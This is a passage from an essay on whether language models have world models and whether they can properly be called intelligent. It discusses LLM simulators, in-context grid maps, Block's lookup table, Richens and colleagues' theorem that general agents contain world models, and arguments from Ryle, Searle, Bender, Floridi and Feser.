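Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs as simulators, the top of Andreas's scale. They used text-only environments. An agent types "open the fridge", for example, and the environment returns a description of what is inside. The LLM replaced the environment and wrote the reply, which counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly.

The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from a prompt, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Li, Wang and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of recorded sessions. The last column shows whether the small model stays accurate over a whole task. An agent carries out the task inside the small model's simulation, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's normal success rate. If the agent normally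 succeeds at 50 tasks out of 100 and its replayed actions succeed at 45, the ratio is 0.9.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Trained Qwen | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

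The low figures for TextWorld are partly due to strict marking, since there are many ways to describe the same room. WebShop is inherently hard to simulate, because a simulator can't predict what a search for "red kettle" will return without information about the shop's stock. Supplying real search results at the start raised one agent's replay ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The household simulator also worked in rooms with new layouts, and even in types of room that it hadn't seen in training. Memorised replies can't explain this, so it is evidence for the strong sense, at least within a small world with fixed rules. The evidence is limited because the simulator received a full description of the household at the start, so it had to track changes but not discover what was there. It was also less reliable with weaker agents, whose odd actions differed from those in its training data. Li, Wang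 and colleagues judged the models by their replies, so the study doesn't show how the simulation works inside them.

### Worlds that exist only in the prompt

All the networks discussed so far learned about their worlds in training. An agent that starts work in an unfamiliar office or codebase has to build its model as it works, from what it reads. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small invented worlds.

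In one experiment, researchers assigned ordinary words at random to the squares of a grid, so that "city" might be above "lamp" and next to "wing". The model then read a long list of words that traced a walk around the grid, with each word adjacent to the one before. As the list went on, the model's internal vectors for the words shifted until those for neighbouring squares were close together. The model had built a map of a grid made up for the experiment, which is a world model in the weak sense.

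Lepori and colleagues then tested whether four open models, from Google's Gemma 3 family and the OLMo 2 family, could use the map, and described it as "inert". The models usually chose a valid neighbour when they had to continue the walk immediately, but they did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, even though the map was just as good. In a harder task, the models saw pairs of words that followed a rule such as "two squares down" and had to apply the rule to a new word. They scored about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid and generally less on other tasks. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty.

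They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. These did better when the words were arranged along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt included the coordinates.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues raised accuracy in all nine models they tested by putting up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and its own assignment of words to squares, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to another. Lepori and colleagues had tried up to three examples with the same assignment each time, and these hadn't helped.

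The examples made the model rely more on its map but didn't improve the map itself, since probes could read the grid equally well with or without them. Matsutani and colleagues tested this reliance by erasing the part of the activity that encoded the grid and, for comparison, an unrelated part of the same size. In the three Qwen models they studied most closely, the extra harm from erasing the grid was greater when the prompt contained examples. This is evidence for the middle sense, and it shows that the answer can depend on the prompt as well as the network. Matsutani and colleagues describe the models' use of the map as still partial, and some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out words that couldn't be the answer.

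### From small networks to frontier models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from networks that researchers trained from scratch on one kind of data. Othello-GPT shows that predicting the next token can produce a representation of the board that the network uses, and the orbit experiment shows that nearly perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a model that is useful for anything else. These experiments show what is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens in a frontier LLM.

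One difference between a frontier model and a network trained only to predict orbits is that the frontier model learns from text about nearly everything. The orbit network does not need to represent forces, but representing them is more useful for a model that also has to continue physics lectures, engineering reports and worked exam answers. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) give some theoretical support for this in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* They prove that a network trained on many tasks can recover the hidden variables behind its data if it favours simple functions of a certain kind. The proof concerns idealised networks, though, and they find that the result is sensitive to architecture.

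Other weaknesses may well affect LLMs too. LLMs also process numbers as tokens, so they could have the same problem with the 7,000 bins, although they are trained on far more examples of numbers in use. The failure to use a map built from the prompt has already appeared in models much larger than Othello-GPT.

It is also harder to look inside frontier models. Lepori and colleagues had no access to the internal activity of GPT-5 or Gemini, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the grid. The descriptions were not always right, even with lenient marking. Developers can examine their own models' internal activity. Anthropic's work on how Claude predicts line breaks found a representation that the model does use, but it covers only a count of characters, which is a very small part of the world.

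The main evidence about the newest models is their behaviour, which has improved a great deal since GPT-5 failed on the grids. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people usually need. It is hard to see how it could do this without tracking each game's state and the effects of its actions, and using both to reach a goal. That is close to a world model in the strong sense, at least for games.

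Some of that world model may be in the text the system writes for itself and not in the network's activity. A reasoning model can write down that the key is behind the red door and read it again twenty moves later. GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse on the games when it couldn't carry its private reasoning from one move to the next. The larger of the two Gemini models also did worse on the grid tasks when Lepori and colleagues removed its written reasoning, though the smaller one sometimes did better. A probe that reads only the network's activity could therefore miss part of the world model an agent is using.

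## Does a system need a world model to be smart?

If researchers established that a language model had no world model in any sense, it could still do everything it did before. Whether it could be smart depends on what we require of a system to call it smart.

### What people call smart

Carson Johnston's post for Western University describes "smart" as a success term, which we mostly use to compare people or animals. We call a child smart for learning quickly, or a dog smart for working out how to open a gate. We also use the word for chess moves, and for phones that do more than make calls.

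We use "smart" to praise either a product or the process behind it. A smart move is a good one that is hard to see. It is just as smart if the player got it from a friend, but then we wouldn't call the player smart for making it. When we call a phone smart, we praise only the product, since nobody thinks the phone has figured anything out. So someone can consistently say that a language model gives smart answers while doubting that the model itself is smart.

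The blog post *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart* accepts that fluent text may have enormous economic value, but says that a system producing it without comprehension is not smart. It defines knowledge as justified true belief and argues that a language model can't justify anything because it has no internal conception of truth. It leaves open that some future architecture with a real world model might do better.

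This argument requires both that language models have no world model and that nothing can be smart without a world model and a conception of truth. The evidence from boards, maps and simulated households makes the first premise doubtful as a general claim. Requiring a conception of truth seems too strong, since a dog that opens gates seems smart but probably has no such conception. A world model is a more plausible requirement, and there is a famous argument that good answers alone are not enough for intelligence.

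### Block's table

The look-up table that Tim Maudlin used against the case for general intelligence is a version of one in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might always ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster",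 because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

His other example is Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, we can learn nothing from his games about how good he is at chess.

Block accepts that a designed machine could be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he would count the resulting intelligence as its own. He also doesn't require a machine to think as we do. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles like us but process information quite differently, and he says it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent.

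So Block rules out one way of producing intelligent behaviour but doesn't require any particular alternative. He says the lookup table lacks some "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he would like to be able to say more. A world model might be what is missing, but his argument doesn't show that.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine would not be a counterexample to behaviourism. But Block stipulates that the machine can reply as sensibly as a person to anything typed within the hour, so the behaviourist has to find a difference in behaviour that this stipulation doesn't cover.

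### What the size of the table tells us

Suppose each point in a conversation has ten sensible next words. A conversation of 1,000 words can then go 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The machine needs only one reply to each remark, so if half the words are its own, the number falls to 10⁵⁰⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms.

Block reached 10¹⁵⁰⁰ by a different route and did not see it as a problem for his argument. If intelligence just *means* the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity is intelligent, including a machine that nobody could ever build. One conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. He seems right, so how a system produces its behaviour can matter, in principle, to whether it is intelligent.

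Block says that his machine, a lookup table, substitutes memory for intelligence, but a language model has far too little memory to do the same. Even if each of a trillion (10¹²) parameters could store a whole conversation, with ten choices per word the table would be full after 12 words, so the model has to generalise.

Block also describes a smaller, more worrying machine that would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, which turned "my father is afraid of everybody" into a question about the speaker's father. He thinks this machine might do as well as most people in a Turing test, since people get bored and ramble. A language model could in principle be a much better version of it. The model's size doesn't rule this out, so we have to look at how it handles problems for which nobody could have prepared tricks.

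One could also repair the definition by requiring a system to avoid an exponential explosion of search, which the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held to be the task of intelligence. This would exclude Block's table, which grows tenfold with each extra word. Block answers that the repair concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the process. He also thinks it would count the wrong machines as intelligent. A computer could work out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body, with no explosion, but Block says it would only be computing trajectories.

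That example is much less convincing than the table, because nobody wrote the replies in advance and the simulation would reproduce whatever goes on in your head when you think. The first answer is better, but it does not count against defining intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across domains. That definition takes resources into account, and a table with 10⁵⁰⁰ entries is extremely inefficient, so the definition excludes Block's machine without requiring a world model.

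### A proof that general agents contain world models

A definition of intelligence may not need to mention a world model if every sufficiently capable agent has one anyway. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. It defines a world model as an estimate, for every situation and action, of how likely each possible next situation is. This is more than a representation of the current situation, such as a map of an Othello board.

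The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's grip lifts a cup 70% of the time, but we don't know this. We let the robot choose between two goals, each with ten attempts. If it presses a green button first, it must succeed at most *r* times. If it presses a red button first, it must succeed more than *r* times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. When *r* is 6, it presses red, because the chance of more than six successes is 65%. When *r* is 7, it presses green, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. We can infer from this switch that the grip works between about 65% and 74% of the time, without looking inside the robot. With 100 attempts, the range is about one percentage point wide. Repeating this for every action and outcome gives the whole model.

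A real agent makes mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. The error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can pursue in sequence. The agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the allowed shortfall. For the grip, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the limit rises to about 0.2. But if it can do that with sequences of 10,001 sub-goals, the limit falls to 0.02, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

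The proof does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. For these agents n = 1, which makes the formula divide by zero, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that nothing useful can be recovered from them. Such an agent needs to know which action has the best chance of success, but not how good that chance is. It makes the same choice whether its two options have chances of 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%.

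The theorem holds whatever goes on inside the agent, which makes it powerful but limits what we can learn from it about being smart. It would apply to a version of Block's machine that stored the best action for every situation and goal. We could infer accurate probabilities from that machine's choices, although nothing in it makes predictions. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The information in that model must be somewhere in the agent, but a simple probe might not be able to read it.

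### Do LLM agents meet the conditions?

Taken literally, they don't, but later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent be competent everywhere.

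| Condition in the original theorem | A typical LLM agent | Can it be relaxed? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite world whose rules don't change | Websites, programs and colleagues change | Not in these papers |
| Every situation can be reached from every other | Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone | Not in these papers |
| The agent sees the whole situation | It sees one page or file at a time | Yes (Cifuentes) |
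| The agent never acts at random | Its software often picks tokens partly at random | Yes, if δ is below one half (Cifuentes) |
| A limit on failure for every goal up to some length | It does well at some goals and fails others completely | Partly (Lu and colleagues) |

The extended theorem does not require the agent to see everything. Oddly, it implies that even in a world where every situation looks the same, a competent agent must know how that world works, though it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern the real situation, not what the agent observes, so the agent can reach a goal without noticing. After its first choice, it can move at random until the right situations come up. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem fail.

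The last condition matters most for LLM agents because their abilities are uneven. Richens and colleagues tested agents that violated it in a small random world with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, but the world model recovered from them was accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Lu and colleagues go further by certifying an agent's model one piece at a time. They point out that a web task often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a form, and that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of anything irrelevant to the task. They look only at goals whose best chance of success depends on a single probability. If the agent does well on those goals, it must have that probability nearly right, even if the rest of its model is wrong. Their limit on the error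 is also tighter. For a probability of 0.7, with n = 20 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.04, compared with 0.15 from the original formula.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for goals given in language. An agent that can achieve such goals across many tasks must have a partial world model, which covers the actions that are possible in its current situation. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it but not one across the room. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, planning with a partial model taken from an LLM achieved higher rewards than planning with a full one, because it wasted less effort on actions that couldn't work.

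An agent with only one goal needs far less information about its world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that collects as much of a fixed reward as possible in a world it can see completely. If nothing is known about the world beforehand, the agent's best strategy contains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it, where n is now the number of situations and m the number of actions. With 20 situations and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the same world takes 1,900 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the original theorem unnatural, and few people would want a robot to pursue a goal such as lifting a cup at most seven times.

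The original theorem concerns an agent that is already competent at many goals, so it does not directly apply to GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where Astra had to learn each game as it played. The theorem gives us reason to expect LLM agents to have partial world models in areas where they reliably carry out long and varied tasks, such as repairing software, but little reason to expect such models elsewhere.

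### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a much older paper for the same conclusion, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Conant and Ashby studied regulators, meaning anything that keeps a system under control, from an airport control tower to a cow's brain keeping its blood warm. They concluded that a regulator must make a model to succeed, and that the living brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

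Their proof establishes much less. They count regulation as successful if the outcomes have as little entropy as possible, meaning they vary as little as possible. Suppose a heater raises a room's temperature by 5 degrees, and the room without it is at 15 degrees on cold days and 20 on warm ones. Always leaving the heater on gives 20 or 25 degrees. Switching it on only on cold days always gives 20, so the entropy is zero. Conant and Ashby show that the simplest of the best regulators always does the same thing in the same situation, because choosing randomly between actions with different outcomes would make the outcomes vary more. They use "model" to mean only a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as turning the heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm.

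By that standard, a brick that holds a door open is a model of the wind. It keeps the door in place by staying put whichever way the wind blows, and that fixed response satisfies the theorem. Richens and colleagues object more generally that a rule satisfying the theorem could assign the same action to every situation. The theorem's measure of success is also odd, since a heating system that kept a room at a steady 40 degrees would count as perfect. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some equally successful regulators aren't models, and call those unnecessarily complex.

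*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth's verdict that the theorem has what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. *Fixing the good regulator theorem* suggests that the original paper has more than 1,300 citations because people simply read its confident title. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is an improvement. A brick could not choose correctly between lifting a cup at most seven times and lifting it more than seven times, and the probabilities recovered from an agent that can would let us predict what happens next.

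### Can a stock of heuristics be smart?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because "the world is its own best model". For example, you can find out whether there is milk by opening the fridge. Looking is often a good way to learn the present state of the world, but it helps less with the results of actions you haven't taken yet, which are the subject of the theorem by Richens and colleagues.

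A system can do a lot with rules of thumb, though. A robot in a building with 20 rooms might have no map, only a rule for getting from each room to each other room, such as "to get from the kitchen to the study, leave by the left-hand door". Together, these 380 rules can take it on any of more than six trillion tours of ten rooms. It would be strange to deny that this ability is broad just because the robot has no map. But several rules may fail at once if someone locks a door, and they don't help the robot choose between two tours when one is more likely to succeed. More rules could help it choose, but once it chose well across enough long tours, we could use its choices to work out the chances of getting through each door.

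Heuristics and world models aren't necessarily mutually exclusive. Othello-GPT computes the state of the board from many local rules, and a large enough collection of good rules may contain a world model even if no single rule looks like one.

People rely on heuristics too, and their models of the world are patchy. A good driver may have wrong ideas about how an engine works, and a good baker may not know why bread rises. Nobody thinks they are less smart at driving or baking as a result, because these gaps and mistakes make little difference until something unusual goes wrong. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a machine's world model need not capture every aspect of the environment either. It would be unfair to demand a complete and consistent world model from a language model when no person has one.

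A complete world model wouldn't guarantee insight either. Gupta and Pruthi borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this and explain it by the fact that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi consider adding "641 is prime" to the model, but they think the claim that understanding is having a world model becomes hard to test if we can keep adding abstract facts like this. Their example seems to show that some models are smarter than others. Someone who knows what the dominoes compute can predict at once what will happen with 643, while someone who only tracks dominoes has to trace them again.

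### World models and breadth

Critics of language models tend to ask for a world model, and defenders tend to point to breadth. If the theorem applies even roughly, the two are connected: breadth implies a world model when it covers many sequences of steps in which later success depends on earlier results. A system could answer single questions on a thousand subjects and still be short-sighted in the theorem's sense, in which case its choices needn't reveal how likely anything is to happen. An agent that can find and repair different faults in a large program is therefore better evidence of a world model than a chatbot that can talk about anything.

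Legg and Hutter claim that a definition of intelligence needn't mention understanding, because an agent must understand a wide range of environments to succeed in them. The theorem supports this claim, at least in simple worlds, if understanding an environment means having accurate information about what one's actions will do there. It doesn't show that success requires understanding in the sense of using that information to think ahead, or seeing why 641 makes a difference.

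If a system that anyone could build handles a great many long and varied tasks, we can reasonably call it smart before we know whether it contains something like a map of the world. To handle those tasks, it has to reuse what it knows about the consequences of actions, whether it keeps that knowledge in a map or spreads it over thousands of rules. A separate requirement for a world model would have to add something that breadth doesn't already supply. The clearest candidate is a condition on the process, to exclude Block's table, but that table gets its breadth from more memory than the universe could hold.

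## Is it a category mistake to call an AI system intelligent?

A critic could accept that a language model agent solves a wide range of problems and even has a world model, but still refuse to call it intelligent. On this view, the word doesn't apply to machines at all, just as colour words don't apply to numbers. Philosophers call this kind of misapplication a category mistake. If the critic is right, benchmarks and proofs can't help answer whether an AI system is intelligent, because the question doesn't make sense.

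### What a category mistake is

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) describes a foreigner who visits Oxford, sees the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor takes the university to be another institution alongside them, when it is the way they fit together.

"The number two is blue" is an example of a category mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, nobody has found a good definition of the term, but people easily recognise the oddness of the examples. "2 + 2 = 5" is false but not odd in this way. Negating a category mistake doesn't remove the oddness, so "The number two isn't blue" sounds about as strange as the original. The oddness can also depend on what speakers take for granted. "The priest is pregnant" is odd to people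 who assume that all priests are men, but not in a church that ordains women.

Most philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s agreed with Ryle that category mistakes are meaningless. Some thought they were merely false, and W. V. Quine attributed the majority view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". On either view, the charge of a category mistake differs from two others that critics of AI often make.

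| Claim | Similar claim | Can a model be stupid? | Could a better model be intelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelligent" doesn't apply to language models | The number two has no colour | No | No |
| No language model could be intelligent | No triangle has four sides | Yes | No |
| Today's language models aren't intelligent | This child can't read | Yes | Yes |

New results can refute the claim that today's models aren't intelligent, but not the claim that the word "intelligent" doesn't apply to AI systems at all. But if a model miscounts the letters in a word, a critic who makes the second claim can't call the mistake stupid or cite it as evidence that the model lacks intelligence, just as no one could show that the number two isn't blue by examining it closely.

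Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, complains in a piece for the Long Now Foundation that the most extreme critics think a model can't be intelligent no matter what it does. He is right that no test could refute this position, but that isn't an objection to it, because no test could refute the claim that triangles have three sides either. Critics who hold the position need to support it with an argument rather than a test.

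Some critics argue that code can't be intelligent but also propose a test for whether it is. William Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, compares AI to a line drawn through points on a graph. The line gives an answer even for values nobody has measured, but it is only mathematics, and Briggs thinks adding more code never turns it into an intelligence. He then proposes that critics and enthusiasts agree on a practical test for artificial general intelligence. Such a test is useful only if a program could earn the title by passing it, and in that case Briggs's claim about code is a prediction about programs rather than an objection to a category mistake.

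### What Ryle thought intelligence was

Ryle's main target was the idea that the mind is a hidden thing inside the body, a "ghost in the machine". In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) had already attacked the related idea that an action is intelligent because a separate inner act of thinking guides it. Thinking can itself be clever or stupid, so on this view clever thinking would always need earlier clever thinking to guide it, and nobody could ever begin.

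Ryle also imagines a good chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he knows. The opponent can recite them all and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position. Ryle concludes that acting intelligently means doing one thing in a certain manner, without a second act alongside it.

People who deny that machines can be intelligent therefore can't easily rely on Ryle. If someone watches an agent find a fault in a program, repair it carefully and check the repair, and then asks where the real intelligence is, they sound a lot like the visitor to Oxford. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) goes further and uses Ryle to argue that language models do have "intellectual powers", since he located these in complex performances and not in hidden inner rules.

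But Ryle didn't think good performance was enough for intelligence. In *The Concept of Mind*, he noted that a clock keeps good time and a trained seal does its tricks flawlessly, yet we don't call them intelligent. An intelligent performer must also apply standards, by noticing lapses, correcting them and learning from them. Ryle also thought intelligence shows itself in many different ways, and described such abilities as "dispositions the exercises of which are indefinitely heterogeneous" (quoted in *Ryle and Behaviorism*, 2012).

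A calculator clearly fails these conditions. An agent that tries a different repair after its first one fails a test seems to meet them, at least during the task. Ryle was writing about people and might have objected to applying his account to machines. Still, if we take his account at face value, we can find out whether a machine is intelligent by watching how it does a great many things, which those who allege a category mistake deny.

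### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender is the best-known defender of the view that language models learn the form of language but not its meaning. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on desert islands. It becomes so good at predicting their messages that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what to say, because it knows only which messages tend to follow which. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from form alone.

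John Searle had made a more general argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People push Chinese writing under the door, and the man uses the book to work out which symbols to send back. His answers are perfect, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program does only what the man does, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

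Good performance threatens only Bender and Koller's argument, because their octopus fails while the man in the room never does. A current language model would give sensible advice about the bear. If it can do so simply because it has read what people wrote about bears, then the octopus failed because the two islanders hadn't written enough, not because it had only form. Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers also increasingly train on data other than text, such as images, and that an agent receives the results of its own actions. An agent that writes and runs a program learns something about what the program does, as well as which characters usually follow which.

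Searle's argument is harder to answer. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand. But he could also discuss a Chinese poem for an hour in Chinese and be unable to tell you in English what it was about. It isn't obvious whether this shows that no understanding took place or only that the man can't access it.

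In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer says the Chinese room argument is circular. He thinks we deny that the man in the room knows Chinese merely because he doesn't function like people who do. That seems unfair to Searle, whose reason is that the man himself can tell the symbols mean nothing to him.

However, this reason also limits the argument. The man lacks something he would notice having, so the argument may be about the experience of understanding. Someone who defines intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve could accept everything Searle says and still call the room intelligent. Searle's conclusion rules out intelligence only if intelligence requires this kind of understanding. Even then, the claim would be that no program could be intelligent, which differs from a category mistake because it makes sense to ask whether the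 room understands Chinese, even though Searle answers no.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a different objection that does concern categories: "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use the term for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech or match photographs of faces. She argues that grouping these programs suggests a single flexible thing, although each was built for its own purpose. She is right that "AI is intelligent" is a poor sentence, rather like "transport is fast". But one can still ask whether a particular agent that translates, programs and plans is intelligent, just as one can ask how fast a particular train is.

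### Libraries, print and language models

In a podcast episode, *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik discusses a 2025 paper in *Science* that she wrote with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They think we should see large models as a new cultural and social technology rather than as intelligent agents. People have long built tools for organising information and passing it on, from language and writing to print and libraries. On this view, a language model gives its users access to what other people have written.

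Calling a library intelligent looks like a category mistake, and so does calling it stupid. If a language model is the same kind of thing as a library, calling it intelligent is a category mistake too, but we have to look at what the model does to decide whether it is. A library contains an answer only after somebody has found it and put it on a shelf, whereas GPT-6 Astra did not learn how to play the ARC-AGI-3 games from any book.

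One could reply that the games resembled others in Astra's training. This may be right, but it is an empirical claim, so the comparison with libraries depends on facts about the models after all. Pre-training stores a huge amount of what people have written, and a chatbot that answers a question about Roman history is doing something quite like a library's job. The comparison fits much less well when a model runs a test and changes its plan when the test fails, because a library does nothing similar.

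A system can fit the cultural description and also be intelligent. A history teacher passes on what other people discovered and helps a culture reproduce itself, and we don't doubt that teachers are intelligent. The cultural description is useful because it draws attention to how much of a model's skill comes from other people, which Chollet would also want to discount when judging its intelligence, but it doesn't imply that the model has no intelligence of its own.

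### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi of Yale accepts that these systems are agents but denies that they are intelligent. He takes this position in papers from 2023 and 2025, both with titles that begin "AI as agency without intelligence". The Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces one of his lectures, summarises his reasoning. According to Floridi, AI has disproved our old assumption that only something intelligent could act intelligently, because it solves problems and changes outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

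Ryle would hardly have accepted this separation, since for him being intelligent consists of acting intelligently, in enough ways and with enough care. Floridi isn't really alleging a category mistake either. The title of the lecture denies that AI is intelligent, and it sounds like an ordinary statement that might be true. "The Number Two Is Not Blue" would be a much stranger title. Someone could use it to point out that numbers have no colours, but Floridi gives a different kind of reason, listing abilities that he thinks the systems lack.

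Whether AI systems lack the capacities that intelligence requires depends partly on facts. For example, a reasoning model can test its own answers to a riddle before it replies. Floridi could say that this isn't genuine reasoning, but he would then need to explain what genuine reasoning adds and whether we could detect it.

The subtitle of Floridi's 2025 paper mentions the "multiple realisability of agency", the idea that very different kinds of thing can be agents. Functionalists say the same about intelligence, so why does Floridi accept the idea for agency but not for intelligence? He could answer that agency is a much less demanding property, which is plausible, since even a thermostat acts on its surroundings in some sense. But even if intelligence is more demanding, it doesn't follow that only living things can have it.

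van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disagrees with Floridi about both properties. She doesn't accept that language models are free of intelligence, but she questions whether they are agents. On her narrower use of the word, an agent is something that things can be "up to". A model that does whatever the prompt tells it might solve hard problems without anything being up to it. Floridi's more practical question, what these new agents demand of designers and lawmakers, is a good one, and we can ask it whichever of them is right.

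### Simulated intelligence

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks that AI simulates intelligence without having it, much as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Catholic World Report, 2026), he imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that he has found some. The definition doesn't distinguish gold from pyrite, so the miner hasn't shown that he found gold, even if he did. Feser thinks Chen and colleagues make the same mistake when they define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks a system can do, because a good enough imitation could also do those tasks.

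Feser himself defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He says we already know computers don't have this capacity, because engineers designed them to mimic it by other means. He compares them to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However convincing their tricks become, nobody weighs the evidence that they are doing real magic, because sleight of hand isn't the kind of method that could produce it. Feser says the same about AI, and calls this a conceptual point rather than a rival explanation of the evidence.

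In the comparison with magic, a magician's tricks aren't real magic because they work by ordinary physical means, and real magic would need something else. But neurons are ordinary physical things too. If ordinary physical means can't produce intelligence, either people aren't intelligent or human thought involves something beyond the physical. Feser accepts the second option and defends it elsewhere. For readers who don't, the comparison gives no reason to think that neurons produce real intelligence while silicon only imitates it.

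Feser also says that programs sometimes make mistakes because they track the word "love" rather than the concept, and the two do not always match. He adds that fixing such errors would yield only a better simulation. The errors are therefore not evidence for his view, since he would hold it even if programs made none.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to tests that treat thoughtful-looking text as proof of thought. Engineers optimise language models to produce such text, so he thinks the tests are circular. He would rather say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed only when given the right persona.

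Salvaggio's argument works less well when success doesn't depend on making an impression. He grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. The same goes for proofs. Simulating a calculation gives the actual answer, and a program that simulates a chess player does play chess, whereas simulating a storm doesn't produce one. To the extent that intelligence consists in solving problems, it seems to be more like arithmetic than like the weather.

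Salvaggio also asks how well a model would have to function before it behaved as if it had felt a police baton in its back. That question is about experience, and a model may well have no such experience, but it could still be good or bad at analysing police records.

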